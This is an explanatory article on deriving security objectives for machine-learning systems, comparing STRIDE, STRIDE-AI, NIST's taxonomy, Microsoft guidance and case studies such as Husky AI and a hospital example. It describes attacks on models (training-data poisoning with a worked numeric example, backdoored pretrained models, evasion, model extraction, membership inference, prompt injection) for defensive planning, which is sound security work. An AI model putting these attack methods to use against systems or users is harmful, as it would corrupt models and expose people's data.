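# Security objectives in threat modelling for machine-learning systems

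## What are threat modelling and security objectives?

Threat modelling is the systematic study of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what to do about it. Engineers do most of it with diagrams and lists, ideally early, since a design flaw is easier to correct before other software depends on it. Much of the vocabulary comes from Microsoft, where security staff were writing it down by 1999. The practice has since spread to machine learning (ML), in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

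A security objective is a statement of what people must protect or prevent, made before they choose how. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) sets out five for ML systems: three are to protect data and models, and the other two are to prevent model bias and misuse. A hospital that trains a model to find tumours in patients' scans will serve as an example to explain the terms behind these objectives.

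### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the practice around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer it with a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters, which programs handle it and where it is stored. A dotted line, called the trust boundary, separates the parts the team trusts from those it does not. An earlier wording, in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to Shostack's textbook, was "What are you building?" *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that the wording changed because "you" made security staff sound like outside inspectors, and "building" invited teams to reopen decisions about the whole product instead of examining the part they were working on.

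The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack words it without jargon so that executives and engineers can both answer it. In the hospital, someone might copy the scans, or the model might start to miss tumours.

The third question is what the team will do about each risk. It can reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack's example of elimination is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody ever uses again. If the team drops the pictures, it no longer has to secure them.

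The last question is whether the team did a good job. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softened "good" to "good enough" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, mainly to help beginners. Shostack has reservations about the change because it is hard to tell what "good enough" might be.

None of the four questions mentions objectives, but some other methods start with them. *Template* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005), a Microsoft form for web applications, makes security objectives the first numbered section, before the overview of the application. Xiong and colleagues also write theirs before any other part of the threat model. The best argument for this order comes from *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), an article on Microsoft's method. It suggests that the biggest single problem in designing secure software may be the lack of criteria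 for success. A team with no stated objective has trouble deciding whether an event counts as something going wrong, and more trouble deciding at the end whether its work succeeded.

The Manifesto warns against exaggerated attention to assets, adversaries or techniques. This is a fair criticism of a team that only lists its assets, but it applies less to a team that writes objectives first and revises them as the diagram improves.

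### Objectives, requirements and controls

An asset is anything in the system whose loss, change or disclosure would do harm. The hospital's scans and the model are both assets. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gives definitions of related terms that are still useful. A threat is any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise, that could have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible. An attacker is someone who exploits a vulnerability on purpose, and a control is a measure defenders put in place against a threat. If the scan archive has no password, the missing password is the vulnerability, and the threat is that a stranger copies the scans.

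The phrase "malicious or otherwise" means that the 1999 definition covers more than deliberate attacks. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is similarly broad. Its first definition of *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and its definition of *threat source* covers both deliberate exploitation and situations that trigger a weakness by accident. Specialists in attacks on ML use a narrower scope. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Suppose the hospital's model performs badly on women because most of the training scans came from men. This is a threat under the 1999 definition but is outside the scope of the 2025 taxonomy.

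An objective also differs from the requirements and controls that people write after it. "Keep patient scans secret" is an objective because it names the asset and the harm but no method. "Only radiologists and data engineers may read the scans" is a requirement, specific enough for an auditor to check. Encrypting the scans with keys that only those two roles hold is a control. The hospital can replace the encryption software without changing the requirement, and it can give a third role access without abandoning the objective.

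Customers rarely state their security objectives. Hernan and colleagues describe a fictional company, Fabrikam, that wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff and produce weekly reports. The company does not mention security, but the designers can infer several security requirements from its request. The system must protect the data from disclosure in transit and in storage, authenticate the sales staff, and cope with malicious input. Because the reports are weekly, the server must also be able to finish its calculations at least once a week.

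The meaning of "security objective" varies. US federal standards use the term narrowly, and NIST's *security objective* defines it only as "Confidentiality, integrity, or availability." The IADC Lexicon's *Security Objective*, which reproduces a 2007 standard for industrial control systems, defines it more loosely, as roughly an aspect of security that protective measures are meant to achieve, and its examples include user authenticity and accountability. Xiong and colleagues use the term more broadly still, since they include "prevent biased model", which is not on any classical list of security properties.

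### The basic properties and STRIDE

Four properties recur throughout the subject.

- Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can learn the data or the model. A neighbour who opens your bank statement breaches it.
- Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data, the model or its behaviour. It fails when someone adds a zero to a cheque.
- Availability means that authorised users can get useful service when they need it, which a broken cash machine does not give them.
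- Authenticity means that a thing really comes from its stated source. A letter on a bank's letterhead that the bank never sent lacks it.

It can be useful to distinguish authenticity from integrity because a forged letter may arrive without a single altered word, with its integrity in transit intact. The U.S. Code (2011) nonetheless includes authenticity in integrity. Xiong and colleagues list it separately, but only for raw data. The word "privacy" can also cause confusion, because researchers on ML attacks often use it where other security engineers would write "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues use it for both the exposure of people's data and the theft of a model.

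Kohnfelder and Garg sorted threats into six types, whose initials spell STRIDE. Hernan and colleagues later paired each type with the property it violates. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations.

| Threat | What happens | Property violated | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or machine | Authentication | An outsider logs in as a radiologist |
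| Tampering | Someone changes data without authority | Integrity | An intruder relabels tumour scans as healthy |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | A technician deletes scans and no log records it |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data without permission | Confidentiality | A visitor copies the scan archive |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | Availability | A flood of requests stalls the model during clinic hours |
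| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | A trainee's account gains the power to replace the model |

The table has no row called "authenticity", which corresponds most closely to spoofing. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a course handout that draws on Shostack's textbook, describes spoofing as a violation of "integrity of origin".

To use STRIDE, a team goes through its data flow diagram piece by piece. It checks programs for all six threats; stored data and data in motion for tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and the people and outside systems at the edges for spoofing and repudiation. Hernan and colleagues admit that checking each part does not prove the whole system is safe. Parts that are each safe can become unsafe in combination, often because joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

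The six types also poorly describe harm done by people using access they legitimately hold. Kohnfelder and Garg knew this and put "privilege misuse", such as an administrator browsing untrusted websites with full rights, on a separate list of threats that software alone cannot fully address.

### The ML pipeline and its assets

Xiong and colleagues identified assets by following the data through the ML pipeline, from collection through feature extraction and training to prediction and retraining.

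In the hospital, the path starts with collection, where the asset is the raw data, which consists of the scans and the labels doctors attach to them ("tumour" or "no tumour"). Software then cleans each scan and extracts its features into a feature vector, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or the width of a shadow. The feature vectors are a separate asset, because an attacker without access to the scan archive might still copy or alter them.

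Training comes next. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, describe most ML models as a function h(x; θ), where x is the feature vector and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. The learning algorithm searches for the θ that makes the average error on the training examples as small as it can:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the doctor's label for scan i, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The assets at this stage are the learning algorithm, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings engineers usually choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment. Training produces another asset, the trained parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property. Engineers then test the model on examples not used in training.

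At the prediction stage, θ stays fixed. The model takes a new scan and outputs a probability, and both need protection. Many systems also retrain. When the hospital retrains its model on last month's scans, anyone who could send a scan to the model gains some influence over the next version.

### Where ML departs from ordinary software

An ML system learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can change that behaviour by changing the data, and a review of the source code would not reveal the change. In ordinary software, an attacker generally has to change the code or find a bug in it.

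Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with the training process, to change what a model learns. Papernot and colleagues describe a very simple detector that calls network traffic malicious when it lies too far from the average of recent traffic, and an attacker can poison it by shifting that average. Suppose the detector keeps the last 100 readings, their average is 50, and it flags any reading more than 10 away from the average. It would flag a reading of 64. If an attacker sends readings of 60, which pass, until they fill half of the window, the average rises to 55 and the upper limit rises to 65, so a reading of 64 now passes.

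Papernot and colleagues cite a result of Kearns and a co-author that a learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the adversary controls at most a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training data. For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the theoretical limit is one example in eleven, or about 9 per cent. This is a worst-case bound, and staying below it does not ensure safety, because a real attack may need far less of the data.

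Testing is also less reassuring for ML systems. Test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the training data, so a model can score very well and still fail on rare kinds of input, which attackers look for. Hernan and colleagues made the same point about ordinary software, where a one-in-a-billion failure stops being negligible once someone can cause it at will. The problem is worse in ML because nobody can list all the inputs on which a large model fails. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used ML algorithms lack the formal security proofs that parts of cryptography rest on, so most defences are used because they seem to work. The fourth question, whether the team did a good job, is therefore harder to answer for an ML system than for most software.

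### Describing an attacker

Security claims mean little until someone says which attacker they hold against. Work on ML describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker usually aims to violate a security property. In Xiong and colleagues' example of a spam filter, an attacker violates integrity by slipping one advertisement past the filter, availability by making it flag so much legitimate mail that people cannot use it, and confidentiality by stealing its parameters. Attackers also differ in whether they want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a category of violation.

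Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the parameters. This is often unrealistic, but researchers assume it to test defences against the worst case. It is more realistic for a model on a smartphone, which the phone's owner may be able to reverse-engineer. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and typically just sends queries and reads the answers. Xiong and colleagues point out that even this attacker can guess that a self-driving car's model learned from pictures of road signs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, and gather similar data to train a substitute model on which they can practise the attack. Older papers can use these terms differently. Papernot and colleagues, for example, used "white box" for an attacker with only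 some inside information.

Capability is what the attacker can access or control. Xiong and colleagues rank capabilities from weak to strong as reading data, injecting new data, modifying existing data and corrupting the logic. Papernot and colleagues use "logic corruption" to mean tampering with the learning algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the test data and of the source code, the ability to send queries, and "label limit". The last is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Some attacks need a combination of capabilities. To use a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, an attacker commonly plants the trigger in the training data and later includes it in an input to the finished model.

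Together, the three parts make a profile that a team can reason about. Suppose the hospital retrains every month on scans that outside clinics send in, and a clerk at one clinic wants the model to miss a certain kind of tumour. The clerk is a black-box attacker who can inject data, and the monthly retraining lets that data influence the model. If the hospital stops retraining on outside scans, the clerk's goal and knowledge stay the same, but the clerk can only tamper with individual scans before they reach the finished model.

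## How are security objectives derived for a machine-learning system?

A team can derive objectives from its assets, as Xiong and colleagues do. It can also start from definitions of the security properties, from what attackers want, or from the points where it stops trusting its data. The choice affects which objectives the team lists and how much work it spends on objectives the system doesn't need.

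### From assets to defences

Xiong and colleagues surveyed research on ML attacks and defences and found few studies of how engineers should use that research, so they created a diagram of the field, which they call a metamodel. One part lists assets and their weaknesses, another describes possible attackers, and a third links methods of attack to defences and to ways of measuring robustness. They used the diagram to build a threat model for a generic ML system.

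The objectives were derived from the assets along the machine-learning pipeline, which range from raw data to prediction outputs. The left column below gives the original wording of the objectives, and the hospital examples are illustrations.

| Objective | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| "protect the authenticity, integrity, and confidentiality of raw data" | The scans really come from the stated scanners, nobody has altered them, and outsiders cannot see them |
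| "protect the integrity and confidentiality of feature vector" | Nobody without authority can change or read the numbers that the software extracts from a scan |
| "protect the integrity and confidentiality of trained model" | Nobody without authority can alter or copy the parameters |
| "prevent biased model" | The model does not miss more tumours in women than in men |
| "prevent system from misuse" | Nobody uses the model for a purpose the hospital has forbidden, such as screening job applicants |

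Xiong and colleagues do not explain why they assign particular properties to each asset. For example, they list authenticity only for raw data, probably because raw data comes from outside, while the pipeline produces the feature vectors and the model. But many teams download a model that someone else has trained, and Xiong and colleagues describe attackers who publish such models with backdoors. These teams need authenticity for the model too. The list also has no separate objective for the learning algorithm or for the inputs and outputs of prediction, although these are among the assets.

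The next step is to map the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can reach the system. Xiong and colleagues found attacks at every phase of the pipeline. An attacker can poison the training set, or disguise malicious software so that feature extraction produces misleading features. At the prediction phase, an attacker can alter an input so that the trained model makes a wrong prediction (evasion), or reconstruct the model from its answers to queries (model extraction). Retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. Most of the research they reviewed concerns training and prediction, so a map based on it is probably least reliable for data collection and feature extraction.

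The team then draws an attack tree for each objective. The failure of the objective goes at the top, and the branches below it are the ways an attacker could bring that failure about. This small tree, for the integrity of the hospital's trained model, uses attacks that Xiong and colleagues describe:

- Someone without authority changes what the model does.
  - An attacker alters the original training set, which requires access to a well-guarded store.
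  - An attacker submits altered scans that the hospital later uses for retraining.
  - An attacker publishes a pre-trained model with a backdoor, and the hospital adopts it.

Drawing the branches side by side makes them easier to compare. Xiong and colleagues point out that organisations usually guard the initial training data well, so the hospital should probably address the retraining branch before spending more to protect the original archive.

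The last step is to choose a defence for each branch, and it is easy to pick one that serves a different objective. Xiong and colleagues list differential privacy among the countermeasures to model extraction. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of training. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data, not the model. A hospital that adopted it to stop competitors from copying its model would protect its patients' records but would still need another defence for the model.

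Xiong and colleagues call their results preliminary. They studied a generic system, which has no owner with a budget, so they never had to decide which objectives to drop or which branches to leave open.

### Redefining the properties: STRIDE-AI

Words such as "integrity" come from ordinary software, and their meaning for a model is not obvious. *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 conference paper by Mauri and Damiani, adapts STRIDE by redefining the security property that each type of threat violates. They published a longer version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, in 2022. The following definitions paraphrase theirs.

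| Property | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | It is possible to verify that an output came from the model |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces during its life |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced a given output |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing beyond its input and output |
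| Availability | The model gives useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

The definition of availability is an improvement for ML because a model that an attacker has poisoned until its answers are worthless counts as unavailable, even if the server responds instantly. The definition of integrity is less satisfactory because it mentions only unauthorised third parties. The clinic clerk from the earlier example has permission to send scans, so the definition may not cover tampering by the clerk. Mauri and Damiani use authenticity inconsistently, because they define it for a model's output but also assign it to raw data, which no model has produced.

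They define confidentiality more precisely for training data. Let f be the training set and F the model trained on it. Take one entry e out of f, put a random entry r in its place, and train a second model, F′, on the result:

f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if an observer of F can infer the same information about e as an observer of F′. A nearest-neighbour model fails this test completely. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example, so anyone who receives the model receives the data. The test is also strict enough for other models that the hospital's model would probably fail if it learned anything distinctive from one patient's scan.

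Mauri and Damiani decide which properties an asset needs by using failure mode and effects analysis, a technique first used in the military and later in aerospace and manufacturing. The team asks what each asset is for, how it could fail to do that, and what would follow. For instance, engineers hold back validation data to check a model during training, and often stop training when the model's error on this data rises. A single altered example may raise the error enough to end training too soon. Mauri and Damiani therefore conclude that validation data needs integrity and availability.

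Their assignments differ from those of Xiong and colleagues for every asset that both cover.

| Asset | Xiong and colleagues | Mauri and Damiani (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorisation |
| Feature vectors (nearest match: pre-processed data) | Integrity, confidentiality | Integrity, availability |
| Trained model | Integrity, confidentiality | Integrity, availability |

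Some of the disagreement comes from how they divide the assets. Mauri and Damiani count model parameters separately from the trained model and assign confidentiality to the parameters. But it is hard to see why their scheme doesn't assign integrity to raw data, since stealthy modification is one of the attacks they list against it.

Once the security properties are defined, the threats follow from STRIDE, which pairs each property with a type of threat. Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system for Light-source, a European renewable energy company that wanted to predict hardware failures at its solar plants. Sensors send readings to a data logger card, which signs them. The company's own platform adds labels and streams the data to TOREADOR, a platform from an EU research project, where the model trains.

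The training data stream needs integrity and authenticity, so the threats are tampering and spoofing. The tree for tampering has two branches, one for an attacker who injects readings that did not come from the company and one for an attacker who flips the labels on real readings. The signatures on the cards deal with injected readings, so the analyst can delete that branch. They don't prevent label flipping, because the company adds the labels after the card has signed the data. A team that had only noted "the data is signed" could easily have missed this gap.

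For the trained model, Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker with access to the remote platform who forces the model to run on a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics processor. That doubles the delay, so the predictions are out of date when they arrive.

Mauri and Damiani then scored the threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing the training data scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4, and tampering with the model 5.2, all of which count as medium risk. The ranking deserves little weight because, as they acknowledge, DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and experts no longer recommend relying on DREAD alone.

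The case study also shows how much the method's results depend on the analyst. The 2021 paper lists integrity and non-repudiation as the properties that the solar system's parameters and hyperparameters need, while the general table of 2022 lists none of the same properties for these two kinds of asset, only confidentiality, availability and authorisation. An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a general table, but a team should not expect different analysts to derive the same objectives with this method.

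### Starting from what attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks and do not prescribe a design process. A team can still get objectives from their taxonomy by stating the opposite of each attacker's goal. For predictive systems, such as the hospital's tumour model, the taxonomy has three goals:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
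- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or the model.

For generative systems they add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

Their diagram of each goal works much like an attack tree. The goal is in the centre, the capabilities an attacker needs surround it, and the attacks attach to the capabilities. Readers can therefore look up what a particular kind of access allows. Suppose an outside clinic can only send queries to the hospital's model. Someone there could try to slow the model with inputs that take unusually long to process, search for scans that it misreads, or test whether a certain patient's record was in the training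 data (membership inference). Query access therefore threatens availability, integrity and privacy, and the hospital needs an objective for each.

An attack can also serve several goals. Prompt injection is text given to a language model, directly or inside other content, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The index for generative systems lists it under all four goals. A team that organised its work by attack would have one entry for prompt injection but would need four objectives to describe what could go wrong.

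Objectives derived this way include availability, which is missing from the list by Xiong and colleagues, but leave out bias, because the taxonomy covers only harm that involves an adversary. They also cover misuse more narrowly, since harmful use does not count as misuse enablement if the owner has placed no restrictions on the system. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, so a team still has to rank the objectives itself.

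### Starting from trust boundaries

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to start by assuming that an attacker has already poisoned their training data and compromised whoever supplied it. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in ML at the time, because teams relied on unvetted public datasets and had no standard way to detect tampering. In one example, a company collects oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website, and the company trains on false data with no sign that anything is wrong.

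The guidance consists mostly of questions, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others are about whether the team trains on data from users, whether it could trace a bad record to where it entered the dataset, and whether it could restore an earlier version of the model. These questions imply somewhat different objectives from "protect the integrity of raw data", because a team that assumes its data is already bad must be able to detect the damage and recover from it. None of the five objectives covers recovery.

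Marshall and colleagues also list specific attacks and rate their severity. They rate targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important, one step lower. They give membership inference no severity rating because they classify it as a privacy issue and leave any response to privacy staff. Under the objectives of Xiong and colleagues, the same attack would breach the confidentiality of raw data, and the security team would have to deal with it.

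Adam Shostack's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomes Microsoft's work but makes several criticisms. The best concerns a companion document on failure modes, which describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that the prediction changes from normal to abnormal, and states that the attack needs no special privileges. Shostack drew a rough diagram of such a system and disagreed. Someone might well obtain a copy of the X-ray and alter it, but they would need permission to write to the hospital's image store to put it back. Without a diagram, it is difficult to tell which account applies to a given system.

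He was also puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries, because he thought the boundary around training data had always been there and the team only had to include it. He was right about the method, but the advice may still help teams that have never put a dataset on a diagram. He was surprised to find so little on bias when three of the eight questions about harm to customers mentioned trolls or bad publicity. He also objected that review questions suggest a security adviser who arrives at the end of a project. He suggested putting them in the future tense, changing "how would you know?" to "how will you know?", so that the team can still change the design.

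Microsoft has since moved closer to starting with objectives. Its newer guidance begins by identifying what a team must protect, including user trust and the correctness of responses. Microsoft still uses trust boundaries, and one of its security blog posts describes the process that assembles a language model's prompt as a security boundary in its own right.

### Which should come first, objectives or threats?

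Xiong and colleagues wrote their objectives before they looked for threats. In the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, threats come before objectives. ISO/IEC (2023) publishes the same standard under the number 15408.

Under the Common Criteria, an author first defines the security problem, which consists of threats, the organisation's security policies, and assumptions about the environment in which the product will run. The author then writes objectives and traces each one to at least one threat, policy or assumption. An objective that addresses none of these is "spurious". Every threat, policy and assumption must also have at least one objective. Finally, the author must argue that meeting the objectives would solve the problem. In the standard's own example, the threat is that an attacker reads confidential information on its way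 from A to B, and the objective is to keep everything sent between A and B confidential.

The hospital could likewise derive objectives from threats, policies and assumptions. The threat that a clerk sends altered scans leads to an objective to protect the integrity of retraining data. A policy that the model must serve women and men equally well leads to an objective to limit bias, even though no attacker is involved. If the hospital assumes that only its own staff can enter the server room, it needs an objective for the building, such as keeping a working lock on the door.

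A team can set objectives before or after it identifies threats, and both orders have weaknesses. A team that starts with objectives can easily write some that no threat justifies, and then spend money on them. It can also leave out an objective that its own threats call for. Xiong and colleagues describe several attacks on availability but do not include availability among their objectives. They would have noticed the omission if they had traced each threat to an objective.

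A team that derives its security objectives from a list of threats can only protect against the threats it has thought of. If it made the list before anyone had described membership inference, its objectives might not address whether a model reveals who was in the training data. The objective "Protect the confidentiality of raw data" would, on a reasonable reading, have covered that attack years in advance. Familiar lists of threats do not fully solve this problem. Shostack does not expect analysts who use STRIDE without special training to discover perturbation attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to fool the model.

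The two orders are closer in practice than they look. The example in the Common Criteria refers to "Confidential Information", so somebody had decided what should stay secret before writing down the threat. Mauri and Damiani make objectives the first of their five steps, but they survey the assets beforehand. Xiong and colleagues describe threat modelling early in their paper as identifying threats and then setting objectives, but they reverse this order in their own exercise.

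Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Mauri and Damiani compared the two orders on the same system, so the case for each rests on argument. The most sensible approach is probably to draft objectives from the assets, list the threats separately, and then apply the Common Criteria's tracing rules in both directions. The rules work equally well whichever list came first. An objective that doesn't trace to a threat, policy or assumption should be justified or removed, and a threat without an objective shows that the list of objectives is incomplete.

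### A worked example: Husky AI

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes Husky AI, an image classifier that decides whether a picture shows a husky. A security specialist built the classifier to attack it, and published its threat model without stating any security objectives. The system is small enough to use as an example of deriving them.

The author lists six core assets: the training and validation images, the public interface, the stored model, the notebook with the training code, a Bing image search key, and the server login credentials. The author then drew the system in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which generated 96 threats. Many were repetitive, and the author notes that engineers often complain about this noise. The published appendix has 19 threats, and the author picked nine related to ML to turn into attacks.

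The table below lists the main threats and adds the objective each one implies. The objectives are inferences, and the last column gives the author's assessment.

| Threat | Implied objective | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps images while they download | Authenticity and integrity of raw data | Mitigated |
| Someone alters stored training or validation images | Integrity of raw data | Partly mitigated |
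| Someone modifies the model file | Integrity of the trained model | Weak mitigation |
| Someone finds images that the model wrongly labels as huskies | Integrity of the model's behaviour | Not mitigated |
| Someone copies the model | Confidentiality of the trained model | Accepted risk |
| Someone changes the model file and denies it | Accountability for changes | Not mitigated |
| Someone deletes the training images | Availability of raw data | Partly mitigated |
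| Someone reads pictures that users upload | Confidentiality of prediction inputs | Considered mitigated |

The list from Xiong and colleagues contains nine requirements if each property counts once: three for raw data, two for feature vectors, two for the trained model, and one each for bias and misuse. Husky AI's threats clearly support only three of them: the authenticity and integrity of raw data and the integrity of the trained model. The training images are public, so there is little point in keeping them secret. The author does not mind if someone copies the model, and would have published it if not for an upload size limit. No threat in the appendix concerns feature vectors, bias or misuse.

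A team that adopted the five objectives unchanged would therefore waste effort here. It would also miss accountability, availability and the privacy of uploaded pictures, which come from the threats but are not on the list. The absence of bias is harder to judge. A classifier that fails on huskies with unusual colouring would do little harm, but the threat model gives no sign that the author considered the question, and STRIDE would not have prompted it. The same omission would be serious for the hospital's model.

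The attack trees for Husky AI would also be smaller than the hospital's. The author considered an attacker who poisons the model by uploading mislabelled pictures, but marked the threat as not applicable because Husky AI does not learn from user submissions. The misclassified images are a bigger problem. The author suggests limiting how many queries each user can send, which would slow the search for such images but would not make the model harder to fool. The author had trouble placing this attack in STRIDE, calling it spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix. With an objective such as "the model should not label other things as huskies", the team could test the system without settling how to classify the attack.

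## Do organisations set such objectives in practice?

Probably few organisations write down security objectives for their ML systems, but researchers have seldom asked them directly. Researchers have more often asked whether a company has any process for AI security, which attacks worry its staff, and who can reach its data. Practitioners readily name data leaks and poisoning as worries, but are much vaguer about who is responsible for preventing them.

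### Threat modelling at a small company

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three threat-modelling methods to a system at a small company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports for them, partly using a large language model (LLM). One method extends STRIDE, another sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, is a tool that draws on existing catalogues of attacks.

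The researchers compared the results with a list of ten common risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. Nine applied to this system. All three methods found ways to leak sensitive information, poison data and overload the system, and two found prompt injection. None found any risks in the other five categories: the supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it should have), leaks of the model's standing instructions, and misinformation. A company that relied on one of these methods would probably write objectives for its data but not for its suppliers or for staff who trust a false report.

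Seven members of the company's development team then read a summary of the results. They considered prompt injection, poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. Commenting on leaks through cloud services, one wrote that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt such a method, they wanted templates, short training sessions, a link to their ticketing system and clear ownership. The evidence is thin because all seven worked on the same system and rated a report instead of using the methods themselves. The researchers also did the modelling, so it is unclear what the team would have listed unaided, though the comment about cloud services suggests a shorter list.

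### A full exercise in healthcare

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) at Tallinn University of Technology worked through a much larger example, a system that monitors patients remotely. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app passes the readings to a medical institution, whose central system queries a model for predictions. They assumed the institution builds and runs its own models.

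Their data flow diagram has 39 elements: two kinds of user (patients and medical staff), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Fourteen of these belong to the ML part: four processes (preparing data, training the model, tuning it and monitoring its performance), the registry that stores finished models, and nine data flows. They put data preparation, model development and model operation inside separate trust boundaries, partly because different teams might handle them. They applied STRIDE to the ML elements that exchange data across a boundary.

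They found 18 threats to the ML part. Eight were specific to ML, and ten were conventional threats that an ordinary security team would recognise, such as someone flooding the model with requests. An attacker can also combine the two kinds, for example by eavesdropping on queries to the model to steal patient data, then using the same recordings to build a substitute model and practise evasion on it. An institution that gave conventional threats to one team and ML threats to another could easily miss such a combination.

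Jaal and Bahsi write that threat modelling starts with security objectives, which a team can derive from policies, standards and law. But under that heading they list the two kinds of threat they intend to look for and do not say what the institution must protect. They mention bias only as something an attacker could cause by altering the model. They also do not rank the threats, propose countermeasures or fully analyse privacy. Four experts from their professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant but suggested adding others, including insiders and backdoors. Without a stated objective, it is hard to judge whether their 18 threats are enough.

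### How many organisations have any process?

The best recent figures for ordinary companies come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses, interviewed between August and December 2025. About 31 per cent were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices for its risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans.

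The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In its survey, 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. According to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents in 92 countries were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector.

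The gap probably reflects who answered more than any difference in practice. More than half of the British businesses were micro businesses. In these, the owner, the chief executive or another manager is usually in charge of cyber security, and only 3 per cent had someone in an IT role doing it. The British percentage also includes businesses that were only considering AI and had little reason to have a process yet.

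Neither figure shows how many organisations have security objectives. A rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot could count as a practice, even if nobody had decided what else needed protecting.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, IFF Research telephoned 350 businesses in January and February 2024, all of which were using or considering AI. Stedman, writing for the firm, reports that 47 per cent had no specific arrangements for AI risks and that 14 per cent had not considered the matter. In the later survey, 69 per cent had either no plans for such practices or plans they had not yet carried out. The samples and questions were probably too different for these figures to show that British businesses had become less careful in under two years.

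People can also be sincerely wrong about their own security. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents working attacks on the tools practitioners use to share models, in which a malicious model file runs an attacker's code. It also reports a survey of practitioners, which found that these tools had a better reputation for security than they deserved. A practitioner who trusted such a tool could honestly report that the company's models were safe even if they were not.

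### Which attacks do practitioners fear?

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, the most common concern about generative AI was that it would leak data, at 34 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for attackers' growing capabilities. A year earlier, attackers' capabilities were ahead of leaks, at 47 per cent to 22 per cent. Security objectives should last as long as the system, so a ranking that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for them.

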